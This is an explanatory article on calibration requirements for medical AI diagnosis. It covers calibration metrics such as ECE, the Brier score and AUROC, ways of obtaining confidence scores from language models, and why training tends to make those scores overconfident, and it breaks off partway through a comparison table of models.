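# Calibration requirements for medical AI diagnosis: decision thresholds, human review and monitoring after deployment

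## What calibration means for a medical answer

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a system is in its answers and how often those answers are right. If a medical AI system gives a thousand answers at 80% confidence and about 800 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Medical statisticians have long used the idea to judge models that predict a patient's risk of disease. It now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because doctors and patients ask them clinical questions. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, lists six properties that make them trustworthy: factuality, robustness, fairness, safety, explainability and calibration.

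A doctor on a night shift might ask a language model whether a new drug could explain a patient's rash, or a parent might ask whether a child's fever can wait until morning. They then have to decide whether to act on the answer, usually without being able to check it on the spot. A confidence score, meaning any number from 0 to 1 used as the probability that the answer is right, could help them decide. The doctor might act on an answer scored 0.95 but call a colleague about one scored 0.60. This only works if about 95% of answers scored 0.95 are right.

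The formal definition puts the same requirement on every level of confidence. A system is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, the share that is correct equals p. This condition applies to groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so one case cannot show whether a confidence of 0.95 was justified.

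### Confidence in the answer and probability of disease

The probability that an answer is right differs from the probability that the patient has the disease, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a doctor asks what to do next for a patient with sudden breathlessness, and the model recommends a scan for a clot in the lungs, with confidence 0.95. The 0.95 is the model's probability that the scan is the right next step. The chance of a clot may be only 15%, and the recommendation can still be right, because a 15% chance is high enough to justify the scan.

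For a yes-or-no question, the model's confidence in its answer also determines the probability of disease, and high confidence can mislead. If the model answers that the patient has no clot, with a calibrated confidence of 0.95, the chance of a clot is 5%, a risk few doctors would ignore.

A language model assigns a probability to each word as it generates text, but this is not the probability that the patient has a disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, point out that a model may name pneumonia as the diagnosis without showing whether pneumonia is 20% or 90% likely. They used the records of 660 hospital patients to test two ways of getting this probability from two open models for sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. One method used the probability of the model's "yes" token, and the other asked the model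 for a percentage. Neither distinguished patients with a condition from patients without it much better than chance. The token probabilities all fell between 0.323 and 0.337. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions.

Clinicians also struggle to estimate disease probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared a language model's estimates for five cases, each run 100 times, with those of 553 clinicians surveyed earlier on the same cases. For a pneumonia case, the reference range before testing was 25% to 42%, but the median estimate was 80% among clinicians and 72% from the model. After a positive test, both medians were 95%, against a reference range of 46% to 65%. So a doctor who reads a confidence score as a disease probability may not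 notice the error.

### Measuring calibration: 1,000 answers

Suppose a system has answered 1,000 clinical questions, experts have marked every answer, and the system used only three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.10 |

Accuracy is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Average confidence is 0.885, so the system is overconfident.

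The most common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, drop the sign, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Here that is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.085.

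The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A right answer at 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The average over the 1,000 answers is about 0.151, and lower is better. Some multiple-choice studies sum the squares over all the options, which gives a scale from 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

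Neither figure singles out the errors most likely to slip past a busy reader. The unsafe confident error rate does. It is the share of all answers that are wrong and have confidence at or above a chosen level τ:

Unsafe confident error rate = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ) / (all answers)

With τ at 0.9, the example has 60 such errors, which is 6% of all answers but 10% of the 600 answers above 0.9. Lowering τ to 0.8 raises the rate to 15%.

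*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) reports these quantities for five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations, using the confidence each model stated when asked and a τ of 0.8. Newer models have since replaced all five, but the figures show how widely the measures can vary.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Unsafe confident errors |
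|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 0.809 | 0.040 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 0.909 | 0.119 | 18.0% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0% | 0.908 | 0.171 | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 0.901 | 0.193 | 24.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 0.987 | 0.489 | 49.8% |

Mistral got 50.2% of the questions wrong, and nearly all of those wrong answers came with high confidence. GPT-5 got 17.2% wrong, and about a fifth of those wrong answers came with high confidence.

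In that table the more accurate models are also better calibrated, but this does not always hold. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 2,000 questions each. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy (90.4%) but fifth in calibration (ECE 0.094). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy (88.6%) and first in calibration (ECE 0.060).

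### Discrimination

A score can also be useful if it ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its exact values. This is called discrimination, and the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores for the 1,000 answers have an AUROC of about 0.71.

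AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so it does not measure calibration. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then appear safe.

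Real models show a milder form of this. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that an earlier study had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham 206. A health service choosing by AUROC alone would have picked Framingham and selected almost twice as many men for treatment.

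A system can also be well calibrated but unable to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If it gives all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.80 and 80% are correct, its ECE is zero but its AUROC is 0.5, so nobody could use its confidence scores to choose which answers to check. The Brier score reflects this problem. It is 0.160, slightly worse than the overconfident system's 0.151.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, reports that after a simple statistical correction, the Arabic-centred model Jais had an ECE of 0.042 on both English and Arabic questions. That looks excellent on its own, but the AUROC was only 0.600 in English and 0.579 in Arabic. The corrected scores were close to the model's low overall accuracy for almost every question, so they matched its average accuracy but carried little information about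 any particular answer. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without an AUROC.

### What a single ECE figure leaves out

ECE depends on how the analyst groups answers by confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.81 confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.89, all of which are right. A single group from 0.8 to 0.9 has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 85%, so the ECE is zero. If the analyst splits that group at 0.85, the ECE is 0.11. Tahermazandarani and colleagues used 10 groups of equal width and Mariya used 15, while clinical statisticians often prefer groups with equal numbers of patients.

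ECE also drops the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a system is overconfident or too cautious. A system that is always right and always states 0.90 has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no errors. Boie and colleagues therefore misread an ECE of 0.10 when they take it to mean at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions. Because ECE omits the direction of the gap, Van Calster and colleagues treat it as optional and recommend a calibration plot, which shows observed accuracy against confidence over the whole range, including where a system is overconfident and where it is too cautious.

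A plot of all answers together still mixes different kinds of question. If 400 of the 600 answers at 0.95 were about skin disease, with 392 right, and 200 were about preventive medicine, with 148 right, the total would still be 540 and the gap still 0.05. Yet the system would be slightly underconfident about skin (98% right) and badly overconfident about prevention (74% right). The example uses these specialties because they were the two extremes in the study by Boie and colleagues, where average ECE ran from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so some of the measured error is noise, but a threefold range is large.

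Poor calibration can be limited to a much narrower group of cases than a specialty. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model tested was underconfident overall. In most conditions it was right every time, but its average confidence was between 75% and 85%. The exception was moderate Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting signs of dementia and depression, where accuracy fell to 44% while confidence stayed at 73%. That condition had only nine trials, so the exact figures mean little. Still, an average over all conditions would have hidden this overconfidence and made the model look cautious.

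ECE is least useful for rare emergencies because it weights every answer equally. Suppose five of the 60 wrong answers given at 0.95 confidence were missed cases of meningitis. Correcting all five would lower the ECE from 0.085 to 0.080, as would correcting five wrong answers about vitamin doses given at the same confidence.

### Levels of calibration

"Well calibrated" can mean quite different things in different papers. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, set out four levels of calibration for clinical prediction models, each stricter than the one before. In their setting the predicted event is disease, but the same mathematics works if the event is that an answer is right.

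| Level | What has to hold | The 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average confidence equals overall accuracy | Fails: 0.885 against 0.80 |
| Weak | Scores are neither too high or low overall, nor too extreme or too timid | Fails: intercept about −0.75, slope about 0.9 |
| Moderate | At every confidence level, accuracy equals confidence | Fails at all three levels |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of patient characteristics | Fails, because moderate calibration does |

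The intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the scores. The target slope is 1, and a lower value means the scores are too extreme. The intercept is fitted with the slope held at 1. Its target is 0, and a negative value means the scores run too high. In the example, most of the miscalibration comes from the overall level of the scores and little from their spread.

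Moderate calibration, the formal definition given earlier, is the level worth aiming for. Van Calster and colleagues proved that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model do at least as well, on average, as treating everyone or treating no one. Weak calibration does not guarantee this. The guarantee is modest, since even the useless system that always outputs 0.80 meets it. It also assumes that all false alarms are equally harmful and that all missed cases are equally harmful, which is not true of a mixture of meningitis and vitamin questions.

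A patient would want strong calibration, because it makes the predicted probability right for people like them and not just on average. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. It requires a model with the correct mathematical form, including every interaction between patient characteristics. The model must also be free of bias from limited training data and unaffected by measurement error, which tends to differ between hospitals.

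No one could verify calibration for every combination of patient characteristics, either. In one simulation, patients had four characteristics with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations contained only one person, so the observed event rate could only be 0% or 100%. With 10,000 patients to build the model and another 10,000 to test it, the predicted and observed rates for the combinations still visibly differed. They matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients for each step. A language model takes free text, so almost every case is a unique combination.

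Checking for moderate calibration also takes a fair amount of data. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it before drawing a calibration curve. For answers, that means 200 right and 200 wrong, which the 1,000-answer example barely provides. A system that is 95% accurate would need about 4,000 marked answers to yield 200 errors. Authors often show only a lower level of calibration and do not make this clear. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (2026), a review of AI in joint replacement, found several studies that had evidence for mean calibration but described it in terms that fit a higher level.

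A workable compromise between moderate and strong calibration is to check calibration separately in subgroups chosen in advance, such as age bands, specialties or types of emergency. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) describes multicalibration, a more demanding version from machine-learning research, as calibration that holds at once across a collection of groups. Either way, someone has to choose the groups, and each finer division leaves fewer cases in each group for checking calibration.

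## How a confidence score is obtained from a language model

Checking calibration requires a confidence score for every answer, and a language model does not normally supply one. Developers have four main ways to get one. They can ask the model how confident it is, read the probabilities it assigned to the text of its answer, ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, or train a second model to predict errors from the first model's internal activity or written reasoning. These methods can give very different scores for the same answer.

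Newer models have replaced most of the models tested in the studies below. The methods still work the same way, but the figures may not apply to current models.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. The developer can request this number along with the answer, or send the question and answer back in a second prompt and ask for a rating. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a second prompt to request a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Dividing by 100 gives the confidence score. This method works with any model, even through an ordinary chat window.

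When a model is asked to state its confidence, it generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that the number matches how often the model is right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 questions from medical licensing examinations and two GPT-4 rewordings of each, for a total of 1,965. Each model was asked to divide 100% among the four options. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones.

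The paper's abstract reports a gap of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points between individual models' average confidence in right and wrong answers, but the full results show a wider range. Llama-3-70B had a gap of 5.9 points, and four of the 12 models were more confident when they were wrong, by up to 1.9 points. GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points is small compared with the standard deviation of its scores, which was about 15 points. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these figures imply an AUROC of about 0.60.

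Weaker models also tended to be more confident. Qwen2-7B got 46% of the questions right with an average confidence of 75.5%, while GPT-4o got 73.8% right with an average of 63%.

GPT-4o was therefore underconfident in this test, which is unusual. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, asked nine models, including GPT-4o, for a single confidence rating from 0 to 100. The typical rating was 90 or higher for every model, and the ratings came in multiples of five. The two studies used different questions, but the response format probably explains part of the difference in confidence, because asking a model to divide 100% among four options encourages it to assign some probability to the three it doesn't choose as its answer.

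*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared several prompting strategies on questions about medical images. None consistently improved calibration.

Having the model check an answer does not help much either. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models answers to general-knowledge questions and asked only for the probability that each answer was right. The ratings barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones and favoured the model's own wrong answers. They also changed depending on how a correct answer was written.

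A more promising approach is to make the model compare its diagnosis with the evidence before it gives a number. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, built a system called MedConf that does this in stages:

1. The model proposes a diagnosis.
2. A search program retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical sources.
3. The model turns the passages into a list of expected symptoms, with the importance of each.
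4. It marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient said.
5. It gives a confidence score based on that list.

In the MedConf paper's example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a diagnosis of appendicitis. The fever fits, but decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is 30 out of 100. On one set of simulated consultations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of 27 existing methods. Its advantage over the best of the 27 was smaller, because the average includes some very weak methods. MedConf needs several model calls and a search for every diagnosis.

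### Token probability

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a question has options A to D and the model answers with a single letter, it chooses its answer in one step, and the probabilities at that step might be 0.82 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.03 for D. The confidence score for A is then 0.82. This method needs no extra prompt, but the interface has to return the probabilities.

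Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probability with stated confidence on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. Token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones better for all nine models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 (the abstract gives 0.71 as the lower end), compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. For four of the models, the table shows the share of correct answers above and below the token probability threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

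| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | Right above threshold | Right below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

In the study, each threshold was chosen on the same questions used for the test, so the separation would probably be a little weaker on new questions.

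Token probability ranked answers well but was still overconfident. Most values were close to 100%, including many for wrong answers. GPT-4o's best threshold rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a token probability of 0.99 fell below it. Answers below the threshold were right only 66% of the time. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09 with token probability and 0.10 with stated confidence, a much smaller difference than in AUROC.

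A free-text diagnosis is harder to score, because it takes several tokens and there is no agreed way to combine their probabilities. Ren and colleagues describe a model that wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a type of drug poisoning. The model wrote the name as five tokens ("Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity"). The diagnosis was doubtful, since the model assigned a low probability to "Ant". But the rest of the name was easy to predict after that, so the average over the five tokens was still high, at 0.754.

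Suppose the first token of such a name has a probability of 0.20 and the other four have 0.95 each. Three common ways of combining them give three quite different scores:

| Calculation | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five probabilities | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean (the product, corrected for length) | 0.70 |
| Product of the five (the probability of the exact wording) | 0.16 |

Only the product reflects the doubt about the first token, but it falls with every extra word, so a long disease name tends to score lower than a short one. It also splits the model's confidence among synonyms. If a model puts all its probability on one diagnosis but divides it equally between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", each name scores only 0.5.

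Extra tokens can weaken the score even for multiple-choice questions. Bentegeac and colleagues also calculated perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, including set phrases such as "The correct answer is". Using perplexity lowered the AUROC for Llama 3.1 70B from 0.84 to 0.77.

Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the prompt before them. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answers. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 for the same answers, so the prompt determined which measure scored higher. A developer should therefore record token probabilities when the model generates the answer, since scoring the answer later with a different prompt can give a different result.

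*Just how sure are you?* (2026), another study of medical image questions, notes that training chatbots on human feedback makes their token probabilities less reliable. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model writes "C", its reasoning has usually already reached C, so the letter may have a probability near 1 even if the model switched between answers while reasoning.

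### Sample consistency

A developer can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. If 16 of 20 answers are B, the confidence score for B is 0.80. The method needs only the text of the answers, but 20 repeats cost about 20 times as much as one.

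With free text, someone first has to decide which answers agree. Suppose a model answers a question about chest pain ten times, with these results:

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4 | Heart attack |
| Myocardial infarction | 3 | Heart attack |
| Acute MI | 1 | Heart attack |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | Clot in the lungs |

By exact wording, the most common answer has a share of 40%. By meaning, it has 80%. Semantic entropy uses the second count. A program, which may be another language model, groups the answers by meaning, and the disagreement between groups is then

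H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. H is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more groups. Here it is 1.85 before grouping and 0.72 after.

The developer still has to convert entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 1 − H / log₂ k, where H is the entropy and k is the number of answer options. With five options, an entropy of 0.72 becomes 0.69. The majority share for the same answers is 0.80, so two scores based on the same repeats can differ. Free text has no fixed number of options, so the developer has to choose another scale.

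The main weakness of sample consistency is that it reveals random errors but can miss errors the model learned in training, which recur each time the question is repeated. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, so the answers ought to vary. A model that has learned to favour common illnesses may answer flu nearly every time and get a high consistency score. Twenty matching answers are much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty doctors, because the answers all come from one model.

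Han and colleagues saw signs of this with Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the four models they tested on 94 ultrasound cases. Gemini got 70 cases right with its first answer alone and 68 when the researchers took the majority of 20 answers. The difference could be chance, but taking the majority should correct occasional slips, and it did not remove the model's errors. The researchers suggest that Gemini tended to repeat its wrong answers.

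Larger models can be more overconfident when confidence is measured by sample consistency. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* tested this in three sizes of the Qwen3-VL model. On closed-ended questions, the smallest had an average confidence of 0.974 and an accuracy of 78.6%, while the largest had an average confidence of 1.000 and an accuracy of 80.3%. The largest model's AUROC was 0.500 because identical scores cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Among the InternVL3 models, by contrast, the largest was the best calibrated.

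### Internal activations and reasoning text

A developer who runs an open model can also read its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. The developer can then train a second model to make predictions from them.

Gao and colleagues tried this on the 660 hospital patients for whom token probability and stated confidence had worked little better than chance. They trained a conventional classifier to predict the same three conditions from the activations in each language model's final layer, which are 4,096 numbers for the smaller model and 8,192 for the larger. It ranked patients better than the other two methods, and for sepsis it nearly matched a classifier trained directly on the patients' records. For heart failure, the larger model's ECE was 0.07 with activations and 0.77 with stated confidence.

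This comparison favours activations, because the classifier that used them was trained on patients with known diagnoses and the other two methods were not. That classifier predicted disease, so the comparison does not show how well activations can be used to tell whether an answer is right. The classifier trained on the records did better overall, so there is little reason to use a language model for these predictions.

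A confidence score can be computed from the model's written reasoning, which is easier to use than its activations. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this approach with two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-70B and s1.1-32B. They measured the length of each piece of reasoning in tokens and counted how many questions it contained and how many times the word "Wait" appeared. A simple regression, trained on 40% of the dataset questions, turned these three measures into a confidence score for the other 60%. The score did almost as well as semantic entropy and needed only one answer per question.

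The signs of a wrong answer can differ between models. Longer reasoning was associated with more errors in both DeepSeek and s1.1, but in the same regression, more uses of "Wait" were associated with wrong answers in DeepSeek and right answers in s1.1. The method also worked less well for s1.1 on less common specialties. A developer would therefore have to refit the regression for each model, using questions with known answers.

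### Comparisons on the same medical questions

Testoni and Calixto also ran the broadest comparison of the main methods on open models. They gave ten models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 specialties and asked for a written answer that included the chosen letter. To measure semantic entropy, they collected ten answers per question, shuffled the options each time so that a preference for one position would not be counted as agreement, and grouped the answers by the option chosen. Semantic entropy did best overall. At a temperature of 1, its AUROC ranged from 0.665 to 0.898 and its ECE from 0.030 to 0.119. Most methods that used a single answer did poorly on both discrimination and calibration. They cite earlier work on diagnosis and treatment questions that also found that sample consistency did best, though its calibration was imperfect.

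This seems to conflict with the good results Bentegeac and colleagues reported for token probability, probably because the two studies measured different things. Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of the answer letter alone, while Testoni and Calixto combined the probabilities over the whole written answer, including many words that have little to do with the choice.

Ren and colleagues tested 27 methods on open-ended diagnosis, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 on 583 cases from three sources, with the answer options removed. No method was best on all three sources. Stated confidence separated right from wrong diagnoses best in the two sets of doctor-patient dialogues, but it did poorly on cases from licensing examinations, where sample consistency did best. One token-based score, used with Llama 3.1, had an AUROC of 0.766 on the examination cases but only 0.501 on one set of dialogues.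 A hospital therefore can't assume that the best method in a published study will also be the best for its own questions.

Han and colleagues tested more recent commercial models, though on only 94 cases. Each case had ultrasound images, a short description and five possible answers. Each model answered every case 20 times, stating its confidence each time. The researchers also devised a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the 20 responses by its average stated confidence. If 12 of 20 answers are A, with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The highest-scoring answer is the model's final answer.

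| Model | AUROC: first stated confidence | AUROC: majority share | AUROC: combined | ECE: first stated confidence | ECE: majority share | ECE: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

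The combined score looks best, but the researchers designed it after the fact and tested it on the same 94 cases. With so few cases, even Gemini's 0.826 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.731 to 0.920. Some of the improvement in ECE also comes from multiplying two numbers below 1, which always gives a smaller number. The combined score therefore lowers every confidence value, which helps an overconfident model but would make an underconfident one worse.

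*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives the clearest figures for models released in 2026, and they suggest that calibration is improving. It is a test of calibration whose overall results are not specific to clinical questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.5% and an ECE of 0.141. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was only slightly more accurate, at 76.0%, but had an ECE of 0.069. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 82.7% and an ECE of 0.086. Small models can still be poorly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an accuracy of 55.3% and an ECE of 0.344. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models.

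### What commercial interfaces allow

The choice of method often depends on what the supplier of the model makes available.

| Method | What the developer needs | Answers per question | Known outcomes needed to build the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text of the answer | 1 | No |
| Token probability | Probabilities from the interface | 1 | No |
| Sample consistency | Text of the answers, with some randomness | About 10 to 20 | No |
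| Reasoning text | The model's full reasoning | 1 | Yes |
| Internal activations | A copy of the model | 1 | Yes |

Stated confidence and sample consistency work with any commercial model, because they need only the text it produces. Token probability is not always available. In 2024, Bentegeac and colleagues could get it for GPT-4o but had to leave out Claude and Gemini, whose interfaces did not return it. Testoni and Calixto later reported that they had neither token probabilities nor reasoning text for GPT-4.1, so they tested it with semantic entropy alone. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods but could use only 11 with GPT-4.1, because the other 16 need access to a model's internals. Suppliers can change what their interfaces return with each new model, so a developer has to check the exact version in use.

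Sample consistency also depends on the supplier, who may control the temperature, a setting that affects how much the answers vary and therefore the consistency score. Han and colleagues could not change the temperature of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which was fixed at 1. If a supplier changes the temperature, the same score may no longer correspond to the same probability that the answer is correct.

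The larger obstacle is time. For one ultrasound case, GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer once and almost 30 minutes to answer 20 times. GPT-4o took 6 seconds and 2 minutes, respectively. Han and colleagues found that about ten repeats were enough for stable results. Sending the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. The wait might be acceptable for a scan report due the next day, but a doctor in an emergency department may have time only for the confidence score that comes with a single answer.

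## Why and when confidence misleads in clinical questions

In most of the studies described so far, confidence scores were too high, whichever method produced them. This is partly because of how developers train and test language models. The size of the error depends on the clinical situation, including the specialty, the evidence and whether the model has to read an image.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

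Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, then

Expected score from guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

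Expected score from "I don't know" = 0

Guessing therefore scores at least as well as abstaining, and better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can reliably answer 700 of 1,000 four-option questions. On the other 300, the first model answers "I don't know" and the second guesses at random. The first scores 700 and the second about 775, so the second ranks higher. A hospital would still be better off with the first, because the second gave about 225 wrong answers.

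Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. Some human examinations are stricter and have deducted marks for wrong answers. The paper lists India's NEET, a medical entrance test, as an example.

Kalai and colleagues propose a similar deduction for language models. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t / (1 − t) points. Answering then pays only if

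p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so the guessing model in the example falls to about 550 and the cautious one stays at 700. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

Changing the reward used in training can change how often a model abstains. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with equal rewards for answering correctly and for admitting uncertainty. The model abstained on 55.2% of a set of factual questions and 27.5% of a set of hard science questions. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on the factual set and from 49.4% to 60.9% on the science set, so it was mostly declining questions it would have got wrong. It also got somewhat fewer questions right in total. On its own, this reward would give the maximum score to a model that never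 answered anything, so a medical version would have to reward a right answer more than an abstention.

The scoring argument explains why models guess, but it does not fully explain why they attach high confidence to their guesses, which is also a result of training. Stated confidence does not affect the score on an ordinary benchmark, so a model could pick the same option with a confidence of 0.30 and score just as well.

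### How later training damages calibration

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage penalises misplaced confidence directly, because the penalty for each prediction is −log(the probability given to the token that came next). Suppose a model's top answer to one kind of yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time. If the model gives that answer a probability of 0.95, its average penalty is 0.64 (using natural logarithms). At 0.80, the average penalty is 0.50, which is the lowest possible. Pretraining therefore pushes the probability towards the true accuracy.

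Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a chatbot. It usually includes instruction tuning on example answers and training on human preferences, which rewards the kind of answer people rate highly. Neither this reward nor a reward for correct answers trains the model to keep its probabilities accurate.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that the pretrained GPT-4's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions. The match was much worse after post-training.

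Researchers disagree about which step of post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found instead that instruction tuning significantly harmed calibration, particularly when it used poorly distributed synthetic examples, and that later training on human feedback did little further harm. The evidence that post-training as a whole harms calibration is therefore stronger than the evidence that training on human preferences does.

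A newer kind of post-training uses the benchmark scoring rule as a training signal, rewarding the model only when its final answer is correct. This works in mathematics, for example, where a program can check the result. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way and tested it on a mathematics competition. Accuracy improved, but the model's confidence rose throughout training, and the paper's measure of overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362.

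The chat format adds to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answers to chat models as either the model's own or the user's. The models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model. A developer who asks a chatbot to rate the answer it has just given is therefore using the format most likely to inflate the score.

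Not every model is badly overconfident. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers to US licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average token probability was 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers were right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### Differences between models and specialties

Boie and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of commercial models on medical questions, covering 20 specialties and using stated confidence.

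| Model | Accuracy | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
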